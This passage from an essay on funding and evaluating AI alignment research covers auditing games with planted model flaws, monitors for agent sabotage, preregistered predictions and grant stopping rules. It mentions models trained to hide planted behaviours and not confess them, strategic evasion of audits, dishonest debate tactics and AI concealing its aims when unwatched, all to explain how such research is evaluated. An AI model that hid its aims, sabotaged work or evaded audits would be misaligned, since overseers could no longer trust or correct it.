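### A common number for the field

Sam Marks, who works on auditing at Anthropic, thinks these success rates could give alignment auditing an agreed number to improve, as other branches of AI research already have. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, he points out that people who design new model architectures have such a number, while alignment researchers struggle to explain what they are trying to do. As a result, newcomers don't know what to work on, a few prominent people decide what counts as promising, and a team has little besides the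 reception of its paper to tell it how well its project went. Marks proposes that an auditing researcher's job should be to build tools that raise the success rate of AI auditors on a standard set of tests.

Marks lists several conditions for this to work, starting with more and better tests. When he wrote, there was only one good setting for open-ended audits, and it had no public copy. AuditBench has since released dozens of public models to audit.

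A commenter, citing Kuhn, objected that great science creates new concepts that can't be compared numerically with the old ones. The commenter blamed the pursuit of rising numbers for AI researchers' poor understanding of their own systems. Marks replied that people who claim an insight can demonstrate it by solving a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945. The commenter answered that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to name that problem beforehand, since few biologists could have listed the puzzles that Darwin's theory would explain. Both points seem right. Funders can use success rates to compare two auditing tools, but the lack of a success rate would be a bad reason to reject a theory that has not yet produced a tool.

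The number is also less standard than it looks. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the 2025 game to test their method of describing activations in words. They used a different AI auditor and widened the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. They say their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. ICOT's inferences per second changed meaning in much the same way when its engineers switched programming languages.

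A team that wanted a high score could plant obvious flaws, allow more guesses or use an auditor already trained on descriptions of the game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose their auditor partly because it lacked knowledge of the paper that introduced the game. That precaution will become harder to take because future models will learn from published research.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

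There are good reasons to doubt it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they taught each behaviour directly, with a small amount of extra training. This leaves clear traces in the model and may make a flaw easier to find than one that emerged gradually. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, add that no existing model with a planted flaw reliably uses strategy to evade audits, which is what people most fear a capable system would do.

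The way researchers plant a flaw also affects the result. In AuditBench, agents found the planted behaviour 51% of the time in the easiest group of models, which had learned it from documents describing the behaviour. The rate was 22% in the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess it. No tool raised the rate in that group by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model whose flaw nobody planted, so a funder should want results for several groups.

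Naturally occurring flaws can be used to test auditors. Marks suggests giving them released models whose faults users have since discovered, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered people too much, and seeing whether they can find those faults without being told about them.

At least one real audit has produced an encouraging result. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to read the model's activations and found signs that the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The researchers already knew about the symptom, but the tool helped them find the cause of a flaw that nobody had planted.

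Auditing games, in which testers search a model for flaws that the organisers planted, are the best available indicator for tools that look for hidden problems. A high success rate shows that a tool finds the kinds of flaws the organisers thought of. A low rate is a strong warning, because natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Comparison, replication and use by outsiders

If outsiders had compared ICOT's machines with the fastest ordinary workstations every year, they would have seen ICOT's advantage shrinking long before 1992. Teams can game such a test by choosing a weak competing method. The early successes of sparse autoencoders, for instance, disappeared once researchers tried stronger alternatives. An outsider should therefore choose the competing method and have as much time to improve it as the team had for its own. The test suits any method that competes with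 others at a definable task.

One indicator of progress is whether independent researchers can replicate a result. Failed replications discredited Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that several of the most-cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after outsiders re-audited them. A replication is weak evidence if a friendly group reruns the original code on the original data, because it will repeat any mistakes in them. Replication is also hard to arrange for work on the largest models, which only a few companies can run. It is most useful for surprising experimental results that other researchers want to build on.

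For software, datasets and test models, a funder can ask whether people use them without being paid to. Prasanna and two colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research built their experiments on AuditBench's models eight months after the models were released, which suggests that the models met a real need. But one of the three researchers had previously written a paper with several of AuditBench's creators, and users with no ties to a project's creators are hard to find in such a small field.

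Usage figures can mislead, since some people may use a platform only to get something free, such as the computing time on the Human Brain Project's platform. A better count would include only people who chose a tool over an equally cheap alternative and later used it again. Even that count would show only that the tool was useful, and a tool can help researchers build more capable systems without making them safer.

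### Predictions registered in advance

A team can also write down what it expects before an experiment and give the prediction to someone else. For the prediction to be informative, the team must specify which results would count against it, and outsiders should find it surprising. A funder could ask researchers who favour a rival approach how likely they think the predicted result is. If they say 20% and it happens, the team has learned something its rivals did not know, but a prediction they rate at 95% is too safe to be informative.

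This indicator would have worked well at the National Ignition Facility. By the 2012 deadline, its best shots had released less than a thousandth of the fusion energy its simulations had predicted, so reviewers could tell that the simulations were wrong.

Wang and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to properly test predictions made in advance. Before adding more models, they predicted that the correlation between capability and good behaviour in one set of tests would fall between −0.20 and 0.25, with a margin of error that excluded their earlier figure of about −0.44. They reported that the correlation was −0.16, within the predicted range, but that the margin of error still included −0.44. They had no independent record of when they wrote their predictions, so they call all their findings exploratory.

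Teams can game the method by predicting what they already know, or by making 20 predictions and publicising only the three that came true. The method suits experimental work on how models process information and learn, where a researcher who claims to understand a mechanism should be able to predict the effect of changing it.

### Judging conceptual work

Some alignment research produces neither a tool nor an experiment, which makes it hard to judge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where he considers whether AI systems could take over alignment research. People can safely hand research to an AI system only if they can judge its output, and funders face the same difficulty with human researchers.

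Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they mainly check whether a number has improved. In most sciences, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and speculation about the long-term future, they can only think and argue about the work. The label depends on what evidence is available. Einstein's theory of relativity is abstract, but it does not count as conceptual in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

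He is fairly optimistic about evaluating alignment experiments. Researchers can look inside a model, alter it and repeat a test within hours, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. He worries more about evaluating theories of what could go wrong, overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe to release. People have a poor record of settling such questions, and alignment researchers disagree even about which existing work is good.

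Ren and colleagues would argue that funders should support less alignment theory. They call it a counterproductive guide to research because intuitive arguments did not reveal which benchmarks would correlate with capability. That is a good reason to check every benchmark against data, but it is not evidence against theories about systems that do not exist yet, for which there are no data.

Funders of conceptual work have to rely heavily on expert judgement, which has a mixed record in the earlier cases. McCarthy saw within a year that ICOT had promised discoveries nobody could schedule, but in 2016 government reviewers doubted whether NIF could ever ignite in its existing form. Experts do better with narrow questions. Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is strong, even when they disagree about the conclusion. A reviewer could answer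 such questions without judging whether a theory is true.

A funder can also test its reviewers. Carlsmith suggests inserting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments to find out whether AI assistance helps people notice them, and the same method would work on a review panel. If eight of ten reviewers approve an argument with a known mistake in it, their approval of the next proposal is weak evidence that the proposal is sound. An applicant or a funder can also easily game a panel by filling it with people from one school of thought.

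Another indicator is whether the work gives other people something new to do. In 2020 researchers described how a dishonest AI system could win a debate with an argument so tangled that an honest opponent could not efficiently point out the mistake. UK AISI now asks applicants for a set of questions on which that tactic would succeed, so a conceptual worry has become measurable. Carlsmith says the same has happened to older ideas about AI systems that deceive their trainers.

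Whether a theory inspires new lines of research is a slow indicator of progress, and it can favor theories that are merely fashionable. The theory of superposition inspired a great deal of work on sparse autoencoders, much of which now looks less useful than researchers had hoped. New lines of research are better evidence of progress when their results could have contradicted the original theory.

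### What a proof still shows

Until recently, a difficult proof was good evidence of insight, because only people who understood a subject deeply could produce one. AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and proof checkers, programs that verify every step, have confirmed the proofs. A funder can therefore be more confident that a theorem is correct, but can learn less from its difficulty about how well the people who submitted it understand the subject.

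A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions. Suppose a team submits this:

```
definition:  a system is safe if it never writes to a protected file
theorem:     system S never writes to a protected file
```

A proof checker can confirm the theorem, but S could still read a protected file and e-mail the contents to a stranger, because the theorem's definition of "safe" doesn't rule that out. Choosing a definition that fits the real problem is conceptual work in Carlsmith's sense, and no proof checker can do it.

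For a small program with a clear specification, a verified proof is still the strongest evidence available that it meets that specification. Easily produced proofs may also help people test definitions of safety, because an outsider can ask an AI system to prove that an obviously dangerous design counts as safe. A definition that survives many such attempts deserves more trust, although someone may still find a case that breaks it.

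A team doing mathematical alignment research may choose definitions that make its theorems too easy to prove. Livermore could not do this with ignition, because outsiders had set the definition. A useful sign of progress would be researchers from rival approaches accepting a definition before anyone has proved much about it. MIRI's logical induction algorithm meets MIRI's own definition of good reasoning, but nobody has shown that an AI system that met this definition would be any safer.

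### Papers, citations, staff and money

Papers and citations are the easiest indicators to count, but both can rise even when the research is wrong. The Human Brain Project produced about 3,000 publications without explaining how the brain works. Citation counts include citations from critics and from people who cite a paper because everyone else does. Ren and colleagues say that much work counts as safety research mainly because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher published it. Paper counts will become even less informative as AI systems make papers easier to write.

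Staff numbers and spending measure a programme's inputs, not its results. ICOT's budget grew while its machines' lead over ordinary computers shrank. Large teams and budgets also show that someone was persuaded to back the programme, which may be why funders find them reassuring.

Funders can use counts of hires and publications to spot a programme that is failing to operate, but not to confirm that one is succeeding. A new organisation that has hired nobody after a year is in trouble, and a team that has published nothing after three years should explain why.

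### The clearer measures for capabilities

People who build more capable AI systems have better indicators. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. For the best models this was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

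The measure relies on tasks with answers that a computer can check, which may not represent real work, and the best models are becoming difficult to test, as METR acknowledges in the title of its report. But an outsider can understand the unit, and people who disagree about AI can agree that a 27-hour result is higher than a one-hour result.

Alignment has no equivalent of the time horizon, and better data alone will not provide one. A time horizon measures what a model can do when it tries to succeed, and the evaluator can check whether it did. Alignment researchers want to know what a model would do if it believed nobody was watching, and a model that hid its aims would make sure the test did not reveal them. Trustworthiness also has no natural human yardstick comparable to the hours a person needs to complete a task.

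Funders could still borrow the scale. A team developing a monitor could report how well it catches planted sabotage by agents with longer and longer time horizons. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

```
agent's time horizon:       1 hour    4 hours    16 hours
planted sabotage caught:    95%       88%        70%
```

The monitor averages 84%, but its performance falls as agents improve. A method that held steady at 80% might be the better investment. Tracking this trend is a much weaker test of progress than the Lawson criterion, but it would at least show whether a method remains effective as agents improve.

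The gap between capability research and alignment research could widen. Carlsmith expects AI systems to take over work more easily when people can measure the results, and much capability research has clear metrics. If he is right, AI will speed up that research before it helps much with the parts of alignment that people can evaluate only by argument.

### Matching indicators to the work

| Type of work | Most useful indicators | How a team could game them |
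|---|---|---|
| Training methods that change a known behaviour | Benchmark scores for the same model with and without the method, or after subtracting what capability predicts | Train on tasks like those in the benchmark |
| Tools for finding hidden flaws | Success rates in auditing games, with flaws planted in several ways and some natural ones | Plant easy flaws or allow many guesses |
| Monitors for AI agents | Share of planted sabotage caught as agents become more capable | Test against weak or clumsy agents |
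| Research on how models work | Surprising predictions registered in advance, replication, and outside comparison on a practical task | Predict what is already known or choose a feeble rival |
| Software, datasets and test models | Repeated use by people who were free to choose something else | Attract users with free computing time |
| Mathematical research | Verified proofs, with definitions that rival researchers accept and cannot easily break | Choose definitions that make the theorem easy |
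| Conceptual research | Narrow questions to reviewers who can spot planted mistakes, and later experiments that could have gone against the theory | Pick reviewers from one school of thought |

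## How grants can be built so that indicators change decisions

A funder can pick a good indicator and still ignore the results. ICOT's progress was reviewed at the end of each stage, and its average yearly budget rose each time. Whether an indicator changes a decision depends mostly on the grant's terms, such as when reviews happen, who conducts them and what result would end the funding.

### Writing a stopping rule

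A stopping rule depends on a test, and a small test can easily give the wrong answer. Suppose a team wants money for a tool that helps auditors find hidden flaws in AI models. Auditors find 35% of planted flaws without the tool, and the team expects them to find 50% with it. The funder could have outsiders plant 20 flaws and continue the grant only if auditors using the tool find at least 10. If each flaw is an independent test, the chances of passing are:

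```
                           useful tool (50%)    useless tool (35%)
at least 10 of 20 flaws:   59%                  12%
at least 43 of 100 flaws:  93%                  6%
```

If the test uses 20 flaws, the rule would stop a useful tool about four times in ten. A funder who realised this after a failed test would be tempted to make an exception, and the team would learn that the rule was negotiable. The larger test would lead to far fewer mistakes but costs more, so the funder should set money aside for it when making the grant.

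The rule also has to cover what happens to the staff. People who will lose their jobs the week after a bad result have a strong reason to avoid getting one. A year's pay to wind down the work or start something else makes it easier for them to report honestly.

### How one agency manages its projects

The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds energy technologies that are too risky for industry. Its program directors serve for about three years and have unusual freedom to change or end projects. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed the agency's internal records for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

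The average award was $2.3 million, for a project of up to four years. Every quarter the team reports its results and meets the program director, who rates the project green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (it has missed major milestones and may not recover). About 55% of ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The table shows how ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

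| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of the ARPA-E projects that continued after a red rating had improved by the next quarter, so ending every project at its first red rating would have stopped many that were about to recover. ARPA-E has no rule that automatically ends projects, and some stayed red for several quarters and still ran to the end.

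ARPA-E's program directors ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. That share is uncertain because the National Academies elsewhere count only 234 completed projects. However, Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* reports a similar figure from the agency's acting director in 2014, when it had ended 18 of 362 projects. Changing a project was far more common than ending it. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the average project gained half a year and $0.2 million.

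Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that these changes responded more to poor performance than to strong. They argue that an agency that manages its projects this closely can take more risk when choosing them. Their data show that the ratings affect decisions, whereas ICOT's reviews hardly affected decisions there. But the same person rates the project and recommends what to do with it, and nobody knows what the cancelled projects would have achieved.

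Frequent changes to milestones also carry a risk of small goal substitutions, in which a team replaces a hard target with an easy one. Other changes are sensible corrections, made because the team has learned that a target is impossible. The agency's records don't reliably distinguish the two, because its database does not flag changes within a milestone or systematically record the reasons for them. An alignment funder could fix this with little effort by keeping every old milestone on file with a sentence on why it changed.

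Evidence on ARPA-E's results is mixed. Goldstein et al. (2020) found that start-ups with ARPA-E awards did better in business than rejected applicants, but not detectably better than other clean-energy start-ups. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*.

### Five years without having to succeed

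In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly without strong results in time. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

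People tell this story because the gamble paid off, so it can't show how often such gambles fail. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for better evidence at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit that funds biomedical research. The institute funds scientists rather than projects, usually for an initial five years, and lets them change direction whenever they like. If it doesn't renew their funding, it keeps paying for two more years while they look for other money.

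The three economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who worked in the same fields and relied mainly on the NIH. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees. By their preferred estimate, an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%. The appointees also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

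The institute did not choose scientists at random, and it gave them a lot of money. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of patient funding from the effects of more money and good selection, though the extra flops are hard to explain by talent alone.

The timing matters more for a funder's reviews. The two groups' output was about the same for three years after the appointments. The appointees pulled ahead only after four to five years, so a funder reviewing their papers at the end of year three would have found no benefit from the programme.

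### Quarterly reviews or five years of patience?

ARPA-E checks its projects every three months, while the Howard Hughes Medical Institute waits years to review its scientists, and both have a good reputation. They differ partly in when they stop funding. Howard Hughes ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second, or about 39% in total. ARPA-E's quarterly meetings ended far fewer projects, although its projects are short and expire anyway. The institute's first review hardly depended on what the scientists had achieved, because reviewers mainly wanted to see that they had started something new, but the second review did depend on achievements.

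*Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), a later paper by Pierre Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, discusses the conflict. It argues that agencies like ARPA-E still leave room for exploration but give it to the program director, who chooses the goal, backs several rival ways of reaching it and can let some of them fail. All four authors had worked on the National Academies' review, so this is an inside view.

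They also say the approach needs a mission with measurable goals and sub-goals, such as ARPA-E's requirement that new grid batteries have a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. They doubt that it would suit the BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. DARPA, the military agency that ARPA-E copies, has alternated between two approaches. It emphasised choosing the right people in the 1960s and 1990s, and milestones with go/no-go reviews in the mid-1970s and again from 2001.

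Quarterly indicators suit only some alignment research. A team building a monitor for AI agents can report every quarter how much planted sabotage the monitor catches, and its funder can act on the result. Someone trying to work out what it would mean to oversee a more capable system would probably respond to quarterly targets by picking smaller questions. For that person, a long grant with a light first review and a strict second one makes more sense. The drawback is that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which makes grants like this, chose people who had already produced important work of their own, and a young field has few of them.

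### How well can reviewers pick winners?

Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to the National Academies' summary, a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The pattern held after Li and Agha controlled for each scientist's record, career stage and institution, which suggests that reviewers saw something in the proposals that a CV would not show.

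*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall) re-examined the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%, since the NIH now funds few others. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% in a lottery. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

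The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Better-scored grants do better on average, but individual grants vary so much that the score is a poor guide to how any one of them will do. Both studies also measure success by citations, a weak proxy. Fang and his co-authors suggest that reviewers should only identify the best fifth of proposals, leaving the agency to choose among these by lottery or by its own priorities.

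*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out another problem with averaging scores: an agency that ranks proposals this way will tend to reject novel ideas, because they are less likely to get consistently high ratings. ARPA-E's program directors see the scores but don't have to follow them. About half of the projects they picked would not have been selected by a simple ranking, and among proposals with the same average score, they preferred those on which reviewers disagreed. The National Academies saw no sign that the lower-scored projects had done worse, but too few had finished for a proper test.

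### Spending £40 million

These results bear on a choice alignment funders face. Suppose a funder has £40 million and each approach has a 10% chance of being sound. The funder could fully fund four approaches at £10 million each, or it could start ten at £1 million each, review them, and give the best three another £10 million each.

```
four at £10m:                  4 × 0.1 = 0.4 sound approaches on average
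ten at £1m, then three more
rounds of £10m:                10 × 0.1 × k = k
```

Here *k* is the chance that the review keeps a sound approach. The second plan is better only if *k* is above 40%. Choosing three of the ten at random would keep a sound approach 30% of the time, so the reviewers have to do noticeably better than chance. If they had only the small advantage that Fang and his co-authors found in NIH scores, *k* would be about 35% and the first plan would be better.

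But the NIH panels were judging proposals, whereas these reviewers would have £1 million worth of results. How much that helps depends on how informative the results are. A year is long enough to test an auditing tool against planted flaws, but reviewers may learn almost nothing about a new theory in that time. The Howard Hughes study suggests that even excellent scientists can take four years to show the benefit of a new direction.

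A funder that is good at picking approaches also has less reason to start all ten. Suppose its four favourites each have a 15% chance of being sound and the other six each have a 10% chance. Fully funding the favourites now gives 0.6 sound approaches on average, while the ten contain 1.2, so starting all ten is better only if the review keeps a sound approach more than half the time.

A funder may need only one sound approach. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is 34% with four and 65% with ten. A perfect review would always identify a sound approach among the ten. The advantage of starting ten disappears if they all rest on the same assumption, because they would then succeed or fail together and the chance would be 10%, the same as for a single approach. Ten teams that all assume models find deception difficult are much closer to one bet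 than to ten. A funder should therefore include groups that think each other's assumptions are wrong.

### Finding reviewers with no stake

Howard Hughes asks outside scientists of high standing to conduct its reviews and bars its own investigators from taking part. At ARPA-E, 70% of projects changed program director at least once, usually because the director's term had ended. The National Academies found that these projects were no more likely than others to end early or finish with a red rating. It is reassuring that these handovers did no visible harm, since new directors have no need to defend a choice somebody else made.

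Funders can also easily lose their independent reviewers. The US Department of Energy's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations used to release money in phases, with independent assessments at key points to reduce internal bias. GAO, the US government's auditor, reports that all the assessment staff left in the first half of 2025, when the office shrank from 285 people to about 40. By November, officials had marked 35 of its roughly 100 projects for termination. A funder that wants its reviews to continue after a change of leadership could pay an outside body for them in advance.

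Alignment is such a small field that most qualified reviewers are a grantee's friends, rivals or former colleagues. Excluding them all would leave a panel that knows too little about the subject, like the one that chose the Human Brain Project. It may work better to have researchers from a rival approach choose the test, since they have an incentive to make it hard, and specialists from a neighbouring field decide whether the team has passed. The funder should not make either group's pay depend on the result.

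### What alignment funders do now

In its account of the Alignment Project's first grants, AISI explains how it chose projects but not what would make it stop one. Reviewers judged every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101, about one in eight. AISI's staff then helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals in depth, and about six in ten succeeded. Using separate reviewers for the last step was sensible, because staff who have spent weeks improving a plan may become attached to it.

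Other funders are less formal. In 2025 the head of an American advocacy group complained that the major AI safety funders, several of which had turned the group down, had no written scoring rubrics. A rubric lists what earns a proposal points and how many. The critic had spent five years running public grants for homelessness services, where applicants could work out much of their score in advance. The critic said that rejection letters from AI safety funders contained no scores or benchmarks, and argued that without written criteria even the funders can't tell whether their choices follow from their goals.

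One grantmaker said that applicants would game explicit targets. For example, an advocacy group scored on how many meetings it held with Congress could arrange hundreds of pointless ones. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, doubted that any well-run fund had formal criteria, and said that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles. Still, one manager at the fund investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Others may add their own scores, and at one point the average had to exceed 2.9. Coefficient Giving published a list of considerations, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but warned that it judged applications "holistically".

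The critic had an obvious stake in the matter, and the complaint was mainly about policy work rather than research. The manager was wrong about other funds, since many government agencies and foundations do use rubrics. But choosing alignment grants by adding up rubric points would probably work poorly, because scores don't distinguish well between good research proposals and averaging them penalizes unusual ones.

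Recording the reasons for a grant is still worthwhile, mainly because reviewers can check them later. If a funder writes down that it gives a team a 60% chance of reaching a milestone, and why, the next reviewer can compare that forecast with what happened. After a hundred grants, the funder will also know which of its reasons tended to be right. Longview Philanthropy says it gives donors quantitative predictions about the grants it recommends, which is most of what such a record needs.

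### One large project or many small ones?

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for people who want alignment research to grow quickly. The August 2026 post *Industrializing a small field* recounts that British scientists worked out that an atomic bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, not tons, and that the head of the American uranium committee locked their report in his safe. The work expanded quickly after Vannevar Bush won President Roosevelt's backing and personally recruited a handful of senior academics, who mobilised the rest. According to the post, AI safety funders should offer whole computer science groups the money to change direction instead of waiting for people to apply.

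That supports recruiting on a large scale, but not necessarily through a single project. The case for a single project is that one organisation can buy computing power no small team could afford, keep dangerous results secure and make researchers with different skills work on the same problem. It would also be easier to review than hundreds of separate grants. Resolution, with its $160 million, will be an early test of some of these advantages.

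McCarthy argued the opposite in 1983, warning that a single national plan would favour whoever was best at politics and cut work that later proved essential. The £40 million example supports him as long as nobody knows which approach is sound. Boyd Kane, another writer on the growth of the field, argues that fellowships turn away more than 95% of qualified applicants for lack of mentors, and proposes bounties for research results. Bounties need no mentors or stopping rules because the funder pays only for results, but they suit only problems that somebody can define beforehand.

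Admirers of the Manhattan Project tend to overlook how well it supports the case for spreading money across approaches. Its leaders did not know which method of making bomb material would work, so they built plants for several at once. In 1944, after measurements showed that one of their two designs for a plutonium bomb would go off too early, they dropped it and moved people to the other. They ran several approaches within one organisation and could drop any of them on the basis of a measurement. They also had a calculation showing that the goal was within reach. Until alignment researchers have a similar calculation, a large organisation is easier to justify if it runs rival teams and lets outsiders judge between them.

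### Ten-year plans and short forecasts

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a scientist who starts a Howard Hughes-style grant today will begin to pull ahead around 2031, years after the research was most needed.

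Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that the decisive period comes within two years. A ten-year programme would then be useful only in the other 40% of cases, while a two-year programme would be useful in all of them. To justify the same funding, the ten-year programme's potential results would have to be about 2.5 times as valuable. Basic research may sometimes meet that requirement, because a two-year project is very unlikely to produce a new theory.

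Forecasts can also change quickly. The same group predicted much longer timelines shortly before, and its next update could lengthen them again. Governments might also slow AI development, as some funders of alignment research hope, and long programmes would then become more valuable just when it was too late to start them. A funder that cancelled all its slow work in 2026 would be betting heavily on one set of forecasts. Keeping a modest share in long grants costs little by comparison. Grant holders might also finish early if AI systems speed up the research and someone has already worked out which questions to ask.

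Short forecasts have a clearer effect on the timing of reviews. If the time horizons of AI agents keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, they will grow about tenfold in a year. A system that passed its test as a monitor in January would be monitoring very different agents by December, and an annual stage gate would catch any failure late. A funder could instead require the team to repeat its test each time the time horizon of public models doubles.
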